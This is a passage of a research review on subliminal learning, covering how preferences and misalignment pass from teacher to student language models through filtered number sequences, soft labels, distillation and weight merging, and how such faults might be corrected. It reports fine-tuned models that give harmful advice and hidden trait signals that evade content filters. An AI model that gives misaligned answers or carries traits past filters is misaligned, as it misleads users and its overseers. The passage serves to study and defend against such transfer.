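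Hadley and Gultepe raise a more direct objection in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They trained students on numbers from teachers made to love cats by either a system prompt or a steering vector. Students of the steered teacher reproduced its vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of the prompted teacher showed no peak at any layer, although they acquired the preference at least as well. Training only a steering vector on the prompted teacher's data also failed.

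Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from the request "Tell me about cats", compared it with similar requests about 54 other animals, and averaged the student's activations over its answers. Blank and colleagues used the effect of the system prompt and mostly measured it at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A student could learn the second vector without the first. The failure to train a steering vector on the prompted data is harder to explain this way, but the two groups also used different models.

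Even if the account is right for language models, it doesn't extend to the digit classifiers. Blank and colleagues froze a student classifier's weights and trained only the constants added to its units, the closest equivalent of learning a steering vector. Its accuracy stayed near the 10 percent expected from guessing. *zroe1's Shortform* reports that an ordinary student of this kind learns about as many new directions as it has auxiliary outputs to imitate, so roughly three in the version with three outputs.

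The speed of learning is also uncertain. *Liminal Training* tracked two smaller Qwen models and reports that they acquired traits abruptly, within the first 10 to 20 steps. Blank and colleagues' vectors took hundreds of steps to line up. The two findings may be compatible, since a model's answers could change well before its vector stops moving.

The steering account predicts that a trait won't pass between unrelated models through filtered data. A vector for cats has some effects that come from its meaning, such as more mentions of cats, and others that depend on the particular model, such as more of certain numbers. Filtering removes the first kind, and the second kind doesn't convey the trait to a different model. Blank and colleagues tested this by steering each model with its own trait vectors while it predicted other models' numbers. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's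 numbers. But for two OLMo models, one of them trained to reason at length, each model's vectors helped it predict the other's numbers, though less than they helped it predict its own.

### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments trained the student with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and Nief and colleagues argue that traits pass only because of this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students at ranks from very low to very high and found that transfer rose and then fell as rank increased, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer. In their view, a student at certain ranks learns to match the teacher's numbers in a way that is incidentally linked to the animal preference.

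They also found that the effect depends on the system prompt used in training and testing. The table shows the highest rate, across eight ranks, at which students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves. The untrained model mentioned wolves 8.9 percent of the time.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
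| None | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

When the training and test system prompts didn't match, the rate depended almost entirely on the test prompt, so training had added little. Students trained and tested with a nonsense system prompt showed almost no effect. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in Qwen's own prompt made the effect stronger than it was with the original prompt.

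Nief and colleagues then turned the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens. Leaving it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt preserved most of the cat and eagle preferences, and leaving it on at every token except that one removed them. At that word, applying the addition only to the feed-forward parts of the first half of the layers was enough, which fits earlier evidence that the effect depends on a network's early layers. The student seems to have learned to add the preference whenever it reads a familiar word. This may be why Hadley and Gultepe found no constant vector in their prompted students' answers.

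These results fit the steering account better than the paper's title suggests. At ranks below 64, the main direction of the learned matrix alone produced most of the effect. Blank and colleagues also found that traits passed under LoRA but not under full fine-tuning, in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. They reported that transmission also required an optimizer that adapts its step size to each weight, as the widely used Adam does. With plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights, a few LoRA weights with very large gradients drowned out the weak signal. The trait passed again when the researchers froze those weights and used one step size for the rest.

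Tang and colleagues showed that neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary for transmission. In Pythia-160M, preferences passed under plain gradient descent with a much higher learning rate than Adam needs, and also under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. The digit classifiers, which never used LoRA, learned their teacher's skill with either kind of optimizer.

The inverted U largely reflects the choice of settings. Low ranks transmit well with a suitable learning rate, which is higher than the one Nief and colleagues used throughout. High ranks and full fine-tuning need more data. In Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 examples are too few for them at any learning rate, but all LoRA ranks acquire the preference from 250,000 examples, and full fine-tuning approaches them as the number grows towards a million. Repeating the same 10,000 examples many times is no substitute for new ones. One reason may be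 that accidental patterns in a small dataset repeat along with the signal, whereas in new data they tend to cancel.

Reports that a model doesn't transmit traits deserve some caution. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe tuned the settings for each kind of teacher and brought Llama 3.1 students close to a 100 percent preference for the target animal. LoRA makes the effect easier to produce with little data, which matters in practice because LoRA is so common. But LoRA doesn't explain why the same numbers fail on a student from another model family that is also trained with LoRA.

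### Noise that teacher and student share

Hadley and Gultepe suggest that the link between a trait and the teacher's numbers is essentially random. A cat-loving teacher might write some number more often because of a meaningless quirk in its weights, left over from random initialization or from squeezing many concepts into limited space. Only a model with the same quirks could connect that number to cats. If the teacher instead wrote more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, other models could learn the connection from similar text.

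To distinguish these cases, they added random noise to the weights. Each weight matrix W became

W + σ · std(W) · ε,

where std(W) is the standard deviation of the matrix's entries, ε is a matrix of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and σ was 0.10 for a small Gemma model and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B. The same noisy copy served as both teacher and student. If meaningful connections carried the signal, the noise should have partly buried them and weakened the transfer. Instead, the shift in preferences became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, on average over ten random seeds.

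This is good evidence that shared quirks can strengthen the signal, but weaker evidence that they are its main source in a normal model. Noise can also change other things, such as how easily fine-tuning shifts a model's preferences. Hadley and Gultepe don't claim that noise is the only factor.

However, they take the idea further and compare the teacher to a random network. Deep random networks don't preserve similarity, so a teacher that loves tigers and one that loves lions won't necessarily write similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong's results contradict this part of the account. In all 30 of their experimental conditions, students gained more on traits similar to the teacher's than on unrelated ones, and similar changes in the teachers' number probabilities partly predicted these gains.

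A weaker version of the noise account is still possible. Even a random linear map sends similar inputs to similar outputs. If a trait prompt acts mostly as one vector, as Blank and colleagues argue, then prompts for emerald and green could make similar numbers more likely, even though no one could explain why those numbers go with green. Another model would have a different map, so the prediction for unrelated models doesn't change. Hadley and Gultepe, citing Frankle and colleagues' work on linear mode connectivity, argue that networks need very similar starting points to end up with the same arbitrary internal structures.

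### When the trait's own words carry the signal

A student can also learn the trait from soft labels, which include the probability of "bear" at every position, even in a text that never mentions bears. A teacher with a preference for bears raises that probability, but someone reading the text wouldn't notice.

Tang and colleagues tested a version of distillation that uses only the teacher's K most likely tokens at each position. Transfer was strongest when K was between 5 and 30, and weaker when distillation used the whole vocabulary. The bear-loving teacher had words related to bears among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. The researchers then repeated the experiment with K = 10 after removing 43 tokens for animal names from the loss. Transfer between copies of Pythia-160M fell sharply but stayed above the level of the control students.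 Some of the remaining tokens may still have been related to bears.

With Pythia-160M as the teacher and the larger Pythia-410M as the student, removing the animal names left almost no transfer. Transfer without the names appeared only between copies of the same model. An animal's name means the same thing in both Pythia models, so it can carry a preference from one to the other even if they share no quirks. Transfer between unrelated models may therefore work partly through ordinary meaning, even when it is just as hard to notice in the training text.

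## The 2026 tests of whether a shared starting point is necessary

In 2025, the case that subliminal learning needs a shared starting point rested on a theorem and on experiments with different models. The theorem guarantees some transfer between copies of one model but doesn't rule it out between other models. In pairings such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B, students didn't reliably pick up their teachers' favourite animals. In 2026, researchers tested progressively weaker versions of the shared-start condition, first in small image classifiers and then in language models.

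### Matching behaviour instead of weights

The April 2026 *Nature* version of Cloud and colleagues' paper reports that when a student digit classifier started from different random weights than its teacher, it no longer learned to recognize digits by imitating the teacher's auxiliary outputs on noise.

The researchers could partly restore the effect with behavioural matching, which works as follows:

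1. Give the teacher and the student different random weights.
2. Before the teacher learns anything, train the student to reproduce the untrained teacher's auxiliary outputs.
3. Train the teacher on labelled digits.
4. Train the student to imitate the trained teacher's auxiliary outputs on noise.

Step 2 removes most of the mismatch between the two models' outputs, so in step 4 the student mainly has to learn what changed when the teacher learned digits.

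Matching also worked when the student's design differed from the teacher's. The researchers tried two other activation functions, one layer more or fewer, half or double the width, and a network without bias terms. Each of these changes mattered far less than whether the student had first matched the teacher.

Longer matching raised the students' accuracy until it levelled off at about 37 percent, or at a lower level when the matching used digit images instead of noise. Cloud and colleagues suspect that the limit came from using only three auxiliary outputs. Kitkana and Arora's students also had three, but they started from their teachers' random weights and averaged 55 percent. Guessing gives 10 percent, so matching achieved roughly 60 percent of the gain over guessing that identical starting weights did, as far as two separate experiments can be compared.

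Companies often train one model to imitate another, so they could create matched pairs unintentionally. But the experiment shows only that this is possible in a small classifier, and imitating a chatbot's answers is a much looser kind of matching than reproducing an untrained network's raw outputs.

### Compatible output layers

Cloud and colleagues' failed students started from different random weights than their teachers in every part of the network, so their failure doesn't show which part has to match. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, May 2026) separates the digit classifier into a stack of hidden layers and two output layers on top, called heads. The class head scores the ten digits, and the auxiliary head produces the outputs that the student imitates.

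The teacher learns digits through its class head, while its auxiliary head keeps its random weights. The student learns from noise through its auxiliary head, so its class head never changes. Brockers and colleagues argue that the student can classify digits only if its hidden layers come to produce nearly the same values as the teacher's and its untrained class head is close to the teacher's trained one.

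To see why the heads matter, suppose the last hidden layer has two units, a and b, the auxiliary outputs are a + b and a − b, and the class head outputs a. If the teacher has a = 3 and b = 1 for some image, its auxiliary outputs are 4 and 2.

A student with the same auxiliary head can match these outputs only if it also has a = 3 and b = 1, whatever weights its earlier layers started from. Its class head then gives the right answer, 3. If the student's auxiliary head instead computes b + a and b − a, it matches the teacher with a = 1 and b = 3, and its class head gives 1. A student with the right hidden values but a class head that reads b also gives 1. With a single auxiliary output, a + b, the student could match the teacher with a = 2 and b = 2, which explains why more auxiliary outputs help.

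Brockers and colleagues tested this by giving the student new random weights in one part of the network at a time, with 20 seeds for each test.

| Part of the student with new random weights | Effect on digit recognition |
|---|---|
| None | Approaches the teacher's accuracy with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Either hidden layer, or both | Weaker, but returns with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Strongly suppressed |
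| Class head | Stays at chance, however many auxiliary outputs |

The auxiliary head is less critical than the class head because the student trains it and can correct part of a mismatch, while the class head receives no training, so a mismatch there remains. The correction in the auxiliary head depends on the hidden layers. The researchers' theory predicts that new random weights in both the hidden layers and the auxiliary head eliminate the effect.

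When the two networks shared only their heads, transfer also worked between different architectures. The student could have one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or be a convolutional network with about as many weights. But very narrow students couldn't reproduce the teacher's hidden values, and very wide ones fitted the noise images without learning anything that carried over to digits.

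Accuracy also depended on the amount of data. Students reached about 83 percent with one auxiliary output and a very large supply of noise images, but with only 1,000 noise images per pass, they levelled off at about 29 percent however many auxiliary outputs they had. On harder tasks, with up to 47 classes of handwritten characters, the students' accuracy fell faster than the teacher's.

These results narrow the condition without removing it. The hidden layers can start from any random weights, but teacher and student still share random weights in their heads. Independent random weights in a class head don't indicate which output stands for which digit, so on average such a head can't beat guessing. Yet Cloud and colleagues' students reached 37 percent with behavioural matching, although the paper mentions matching only the auxiliary outputs. Something must also have aligned the two models'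 class outputs.

It is unclear how this applies to language models, which use the same output layer for numbers and animal names. Two separately pretrained models start with unrelated output layers, but learning to predict the same language may make those layers partly compatible.

### Transfer through ordinary text

Experiments with ordinary text also challenged the need for a shared starting point. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, Aden-Ali and colleagues' *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* and Draganov and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer*. Both report that preferences can pass between model families through natural-language text, even after filtering.

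Such text leaves more room for meaning than a list of numbers. A teacher with a preference for cats might write more often about cosy homes and independent characters. A filter for mentions of cats could miss this, but any student might connect those themes with cats, because people do. Transfer between model families through text is therefore important in practice, but it isn't clear evidence that a signal without meaning can pass between unrelated models. Schrodi and colleagues did find a few cases of modest transfer through number sequences, but left a systematic study to others.

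### Number sequences between Pythia and OLMo models

Tang and colleagues ran such a study in late 2026 on pairs of Pythia and OLMo models, some more closely related than others. Base models continue text instead of answering questions, so the researchers adapted the usual procedure. They fine-tuned each teacher on 50 phrases such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the chosen animal. They then gave the teacher lists of random three-digit numbers to continue.

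Each student trained on 10,000 of the resulting sequences. The researchers then measured the probability the student gave to the animal's name as the next word, averaged over 50 new phrases. A matching control for each student trained with the same settings on numbers from the teacher's base model before it had any preference. The gain is the student's probability minus the control's, in percentage points.

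The size of the gain depended heavily on the training settings, so the researchers usually combined ten teachers with between 30 and 56 student settings for each pair of models. If transfer occurs in only a few of these combinations, an average can hide it. They therefore counted exceedances, which are students whose probability for the animal is higher than that of every control for the same pair and animal. For a pair g, the count is

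E_g = Σ 1[ Y_i > C_g ],

where Y_i is the probability for student i, C_g is the highest probability among the controls, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. For example, if the controls range up to 3 percent for "dog", a student counts only if it goes above 3 percent.

Some students would pass this threshold by chance, and the researchers estimated how many with a permutation test. Each group of runs with the same pair and settings typically contains ten students of biased teachers and one control. If the teachers' preference had no effect, any of the eleven could equally well have been the control. The researchers moved the control label to a random run in every group, found the new highest controls and counted the exceedances again, repeating this 20,000 times. For Pythia models with the same random weights but different data orders, the real count was 5,730 exceedances,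 while 95 percent of the shuffles gave at most 383.

The test found significant transfer in every kind of relationship. The table shows how often students beat all the controls and how much those students gained over their own matched controls.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same checkpoint | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
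| Pythia, same random weights, other data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, other random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same checkpoint | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same random weights, other corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, other random weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
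| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The medians include only students that beat every control, so a typical student of an unrelated teacher gained less than the table suggests. The Pythia medians also exaggerate the drop from 6.0 to 0.8 points, because they mix four animals in different proportions. Dogs, which transferred best, account for 55 percent of the runs between models with the same random weights but 25 percent of those between models that share neither property. For dogs alone, the median is 49.0 points for models with the same checkpoint, 10.4 for those with the same random weights and 5.6 for those that share neither property.

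The ranking is similar when the unsuccessful students are included. In the dog experiments, students from the teacher's own checkpoint gained 38 points more on average than students that shared only the teacher's random weights. The latter gained about 7 points more than students that shared neither random weights nor data order. Sharing only the data order had no detectable benefit.

This resembles the merging experiments, where sharing a pretrained checkpoint mattered far more than sharing random initial weights. But averaging large networks that shared only their random initial weights usually failed completely, whereas subliminal learning gets weaker and less frequent as models become less related.

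The OLMo results don't support a special role for random weights. Models with the same corpus did slightly better than models with the same random weights, but the differences among the three kinds of mismatched pairs weren't statistically significant. Of the 15 mismatched pairs, 12 showed significant transfer when tested individually. A gain of 3 percentage points roughly doubles the probability of "elephant", which was only 2.3 to 3.5 percent in the untrained OLMo students.

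The biased teachers wrote much shorter lists than the models that supplied the control data, because their fine-tuning had taught them to stop early. The median dog teacher in Pythia-160M wrote about two numbers per completion, compared with about 13 for the original model. Some general effect of training on a teacher's numbers might therefore explain the small gains, so Tang and colleagues checked whether students also came to favour nine other animals. In the two cases of transfer between different models that were large enough to check, the probability of "dog" rose by 4.2 and 3.3 points and no other animal gained more than 0.1, a pattern that a general shift towards animals can't produce.

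### The mislabelled seeds

The released "weight-seed" models were meant to fill the row for Pythia models with different random starting weights and the same data order, but they turned out to have the same starting weights as Pythia-160M. If Tang and colleagues had trusted the labels, they would have mistaken transfer between models with identical starting weights for evidence that those weights don't matter. Instead, they pretrained two new models with different starting weights and reran Pythia-160M on the same hardware for comparison.

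They also checked the data orders. At each early checkpoint, a few rare words have not yet appeared in training, so their rows in the model's vocabulary table are unchanged. Two models that read the data in the same order have the same set of unchanged rows, so this set can be used to identify the order. The "data-seed" models read the data in a different order from Pythia-160M, as intended, but not in the orders their seed numbers implied.

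Even correct seeds don't guarantee comparable models. Another rerun of Pythia-160M used a newer version of the training software, which lowered the learning rate on a different schedule, so the cumulative learning rate was about 6 percent higher. Students made from this model at first picked up dog preferences from teachers made from the same model, but had lost 89 percent of their peak gain by the end of training.

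### Soft labels

Sharing a base model with their teachers gave students no consistent advantage when they trained on the teachers' full probabilities instead of sampled numbers. For these soft-label experiments, Tang and colleagues taught each teacher its preference with about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention an animal's popularity in passing. One is an encyclopedia-style article about an autumn festival whose posters often show bears. The controls used "placebo" teachers trained on similar documents without any animals.

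The researchers tested ten Pythia-160M models pretrained on the same corpus. They used all 100 combinations of teacher and student for bears and lions, and fewer for four other animals. Every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did, whether or not the student and teacher shared random weights or data order. In a separate experiment, the preference for bears also passed between Pythia-160M models pretrained on different corpora.

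Transfer also occurred in larger models and other families. The researchers paired Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights with each other, two of them with AMD's version of OLMo, and a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model. The preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of the 30 pairings of different models. In 13 pairings, the student gained more than it did from a teacher with its own base model. For example, AMD's OLMo teacher raised the preference of two Pythia students by about 30 points more than their own Pythia teachers did. In five of the 13 pairings, the teacher with a different base model had a weaker preference than the teacher with the student's own base model.

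References to bears in the training text can't explain much of this. The students trained on their own continuations of ordinary text, after a filter removed any that mentioned an animal. A language model found some reference to the target animal in 0.29 percent of the remaining text, compared with 0.09 percent for the controls.

However, soft labels include the probability of the word "bear" itself, and almost nothing had passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M once the researchers left animal names out of the loss. Identical models therefore probably had no advantage because the trait passed through this direct route, not because hidden signals like those in number data work across all the models. Whichever explanation is right, choosing a teacher from another family offers little protection to a developer who uses soft labels.

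### Good teachers and good students

Transfer between two models can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. In the soft-label experiments, Pythia-160M passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model about as well as to a copy of itself, but it acquired little from any of them, and almost nothing from those with a billion weights or more.

The difference in size doesn't explain the unequal transmission. Pythia-410M is about 2.5 times as large as Pythia-160M, and Pythia-1B is about 2.5 times as large as Pythia-410M, but transmission was unequal only between the smaller two. With number sequences, transmission could also be unequal between models of the same size and architecture.

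A common starting point can't by itself explain why transfer between two models is stronger in one direction. Both models share the same random weights or training data, so any theory based only on what they have in common predicts equal transfer in both directions. The models must also differ in how well they transmit a preference or how easily they acquire one.

Checkpoints from a single pretraining run let Tang and colleagues measure these two abilities separately. They first tested transfer through number sequences between copies of the same checkpoint, from step 25,000 to the final step, 143,000. Transfer stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, at a different point in each model. The teachers from early checkpoints had already learned their preference almost perfectly, so the weak transfer wasn't due to a weak preference.

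The researchers then combined every teacher checkpoint with every student checkpoint in a 13 by 13 grid. A simple product described the results well:

transfer(i, j) ≈ a_i · b_j · (correction for closeness),

where a_i is how well checkpoint i transmits, b_j is how easily checkpoint j acquires a preference, and the correction depends on how near the two checkpoints are in pretraining. Across 13 such grids, this formula explained 95 to 98 percent of the variation, and 90 to 97 percent when it had to predict results that the researchers had held back. It also worked for three of the four OLMo models they examined.

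Suppose one checkpoint has a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and another has a = 0.5 and b = 0.9. Ignoring the correction, copies of the first checkpoint transmit 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to each other. A teacher from the first checkpoint transmits 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to a student from the second, while the reverse direction gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A model that transmits poorly to its own copies may therefore still teach other models effectively. Pythia-160M at step 85,000 behaved somewhat like the first checkpoint, since numbers generated by its teachers had more effect on later checkpoints than on its own copies.

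The grids also show that a shared training history isn't enough for transmission. All the checkpoints in a grid come from the same run, with each later one trained from the earlier ones, but two early checkpoints transmitted little to each other.

With soft labels, both abilities appeared much sooner. Checkpoints at step 2,000 could already pass a preference to students taken from later in pretraining, but they acquired almost nothing from later teachers. The ability to acquire a preference appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000. But the earliest soft-label teachers hadn't fully learned the preference, so this timing partly reflects how easy the teachers were to train.

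### Why the earlier experiments found so little

The 2026 results are compatible with the failures of 2025 because transfer without a shared starting point can be possible but weak or unreliable. The Pythia and OLMo models provide many clear cases of such transfer, and one is enough to show that it is possible. Cloud and colleagues' statement that the effect occurs only between models with the same or matched base models is therefore too strong as a general rule.

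The claim that a shared starting point is necessary holds up better as a description of what usually happens with number sequences. In Pythia, 97 percent of students from the teacher's checkpoint beat every control, but fewer than one in five did when the models shared neither random weights nor data order. For dogs, the figure was 14 percent. If Cloud and colleagues' five runs for a pairing of OpenAI models each had an independent 14 percent chance of success, all five would fail almost half the time.

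Their comparison of GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B is harder to dismiss because it includes 48 runs in one direction and 18 in the other. But between Pythia and OLMo, most students didn't succeed, and those that did gained a median of only 2.5 points. An average over all runs could hide an effect this small and infrequent. The commercial models may also differ in ways that make transfer even rarer than between Pythia and OLMo, which are small research models trained on similar English text.

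The length of training also affects the comparison. Between copies of one Pythia model, transfer peaked after 3 to 10 passes over the number sequences and then declined. Between different Pythia models, it was still rising on average after 20 passes. Stopping an experiment early will therefore make a shared starting point look more important than it would after longer training. Even so, when Tang and colleagues gave the same teachers' numbers to different Pythia students, the student from the teacher's own checkpoint showed more transfer at every point in 70 of 72 comparisons.

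Such long training damages the students' language ability. In one experiment with copies of Pythia-160M and 20 passes, successful students' loss on ordinary text rose by between 1 and 4 units, which multiplies perplexity by between 2.7 and 55. No developer would release a model with that much damage. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required similarly long training, although weaker transfer was statistically detectable much earlier. Transfer can occur without this damage, since the OLMo students learned from number sequences with hardly any loss of language ability.

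Most of the detailed experiments used models with 160 million weights that had never learned to follow instructions. The traits were mainly preferences for animals, with fewer tests of preferences for trees and colours. A favourite animal is a convenient trait to test because a single word reveals it. Misalignment involves many kinds of behaviour, and none of these experiments tested whether it can pass between unrelated models through numbers.

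## How merging and distillation pass on misalignment

If one model in a lineage acquires a fault, such as a tendency to give harmful advice, merging can carry it into another model through the weights and distillation through training data. Both routes work best between models with a common ancestor. Some methods of correcting the fault also work best between related models, because they add or subtract directions that have the same meaning only in those models.

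### Safety behaviour in merged models

After pretraining a language model, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests. The refusals depend on changes to the base model's weights, which merging can dilute. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports tests of mixtures of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. On ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, safety scores fell as the share of base weights rose, and levelled off near the base models' scores of roughly 43 to 60 percent. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly moved, with Qwen staying between 60 and 62 percent in every mixture, so merging had weakened the effect of safety training without adding dangerous knowledge.

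The paper argues that such merges create no new risk, because the base model is already public and any mixture is at least as safe as the base. The measurements support this for two models, but it isn't guaranteed in general. The argument also concerns what a malicious user could already obtain, so it offers little reassurance to someone who expects the merged model to be as careful as the instruction-tuned one. It doesn't cover merges with a model less safe than the base.

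Merging can also restore safety. According to *SafeMERGE*, fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data is harmless. Its repair method, presented for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, merges safety-aligned layers into the fine-tuned model only where the fine-tuned layers have moved away from safe behaviour, as measured by cosine similarity. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues interpolate between the weight changes from training in a specialist field and those from alignment training, and report that the resulting specialist models are safer and just as useful.

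Some losses of safety are easy to miss. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes answers from models merged by plain methods that would pass a toxicity classifier, even though other measures show that the answers have drifted from the safety-trained model's.

How much of a fault survives merging depends on how many components share it. Plain averaging keeps a quarter of the weight change behind a fault if one of four models has it, and the whole change if all four do. TIES increases this difference because, for each weight, it averages only the changes in the direction with the larger total. For example, if three models change a weight by 0.5, 0.5 and −0.4, and the two increases belong to a fault that the first two models share, the plain average is 0.2 but TIES keeps 0.5. If only the first model has the fault and the changes are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.3, TIES keeps −0.3 and discards the change behind the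 fault. TIES applies the same rule whether the models share a skill or a fault, so a compromised component can affect the whole merge.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) is a single-author preprint that covers one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf trained four LoRA adapters on different kinds of bad data, including risky financial advice and insecure code, and added them together by task arithmetic. The merge raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 115.6, less than three of the four adapters did on their own. Training one model on all four kinds of data, with the same total amount of data, raised it by 128.2.

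The log-probability alone can't show how misaligned the merged model was, so this apparent dilution may not reflect its behaviour. Training on a similar mixture of harmless data raised the same log-probability by 115.2 units. But a judge model rated the answers of the model trained on harmless data as misaligned 1.0 percent of the time, compared with 26.9 percent for the model trained on bad data.

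### Misalignment directions in related models

Cloud and colleagues' insecure-code teacher was an example of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misaligned on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models misaligned by different datasets share a direction in their activations. To find it, one subtracts the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones,

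v = E[h | misaligned] − E[h | aligned],

where h is the residual stream at some layer. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the directions in Soligo and colleagues' models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for the parts of the network that produce such directions in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Three of the five attention heads that contributed most were in the same positions in all three versions. On fixed texts, the activations of these heads in one version could partly replace those in another.

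The versions may have inherited the relevant structure from their common ancestor. Nadaf tested this by looking for that structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on each answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. In each of four domains, Nadaf summarised these differences as a small set of directions, called a subspace. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

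He then removed the shared subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. The rate of misaligned answers was 0 percent, compared with 27.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5 percent when he removed a random subspace of the same size. When he added the subspace to the original model without fine-tuning, the rate was 0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent at increasing strengths.

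These results suggest that related models inherit a readiness to become misaligned in a certain way, rather than misalignment itself. The low rates at small doses also matter for merging, because a fault diluted by averaging might hardly show in a model's answers while part of it remains in the weights. However, removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. The model may have lost the ability to represent a bad adviser at all, and Nadaf did not run the experiment that would settle this.

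### Why corrections are portable too

Corrections transfer between models trained from the same initialization for the same reason that faults do. If the models are still close together in weight space, a small weight change affects all their outputs in about the same way, to first order, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. An unrelated model has different gradients, so the effect of the subtraction is unpredictable.

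A direction in activations is also a list of numbers, one for each position in the activations, and it has the same effect in two models only if each position has the same role in both. This isn't true of the |x| network and its swapped twin.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a correction that passes from parent to descendant. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. A steering vector for honesty, taken from the model before fine-tuning, lowered that rate and partly restored the alignment score. The steered model also did better than the original aligned model on MASK, a test of honesty.

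Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee that a correction derived from one fine-tuned model will help another. Li and colleagues compared the misalignment directions of models fine-tuned from OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. The medical model gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 percent.

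The two faults evidently lay in different directions even though the models had the same coordinates. Format was part of the reason. When Li and colleagues kept the content of the training data the same, the code format caused 52.5 percent less misalignment on average than the advice format. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the directions from the original medical data and its code version had a similarity of only 0.46. The high similarities that Soligo and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to their datasets, which all took the form of requests for advice. An engineer who wants to reuse a correction needs to know how the fault arose as well as which checkpoint the model came from.

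Removing a fault after training also seems harder than preventing it. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a finished misaligned model's activations while it wrote its answers, only 36 percent of the misalignment disappeared. Editing the weights failed. In one attempt, he subtracted the part of the fine-tuning change that lay in the subspace, which was only 0.3 percent of the change, and the misalignment did not decrease. In another, he edited the weights to clear the subspace and then added the misalignment direction to the activations, but the edited model became misaligned at the same dose as the unedited one.

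These failures don't contradict Ilharco and colleagues, who reduced toxic text by subtracting an entire task vector instead of a small part of one. Subtracting the whole vector also removes whatever else the model learned in the same training run, which is a bigger drawback if the model learned useful skills along with the fault. Nadaf tried only one way of translating the subspace into weights, so another might still work.

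### Misalignment through distillation

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) measured how misalignment passes through three kinds of distillation. Each teacher was a copy of an aligned model, fine-tuned on harmful answers with one subject and one purpose, such as medical advice or criticism of sports plans. The student was a fresh copy of the same aligned model.

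The first two methods trained the student on the teacher's answers to everyday requests, with either hard or soft labels. Before training, a judge model removed answers that showed signs of misalignment, using a stricter standard than in the final evaluation.

In the third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores them. The loss is

L = E[ Σ ( log p_S(x_i) − log p_T(x_i) ) ],

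where x_i is the i-th token the student wrote, p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for it, given the text so far, and E averages over the student's answers. If the student gave a word a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.3, training makes the word more likely. If the probabilities are the other way round, training makes it less likely. The student never sees a word that the teacher wrote.

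The table shows how often students built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave misaligned answers after three rounds of training. The rate was 6.7 percent for the original model and 83.3 percent for the teachers.

| Kind of distillation | Everyday requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Soft labels | 71.5% | 31.8% |

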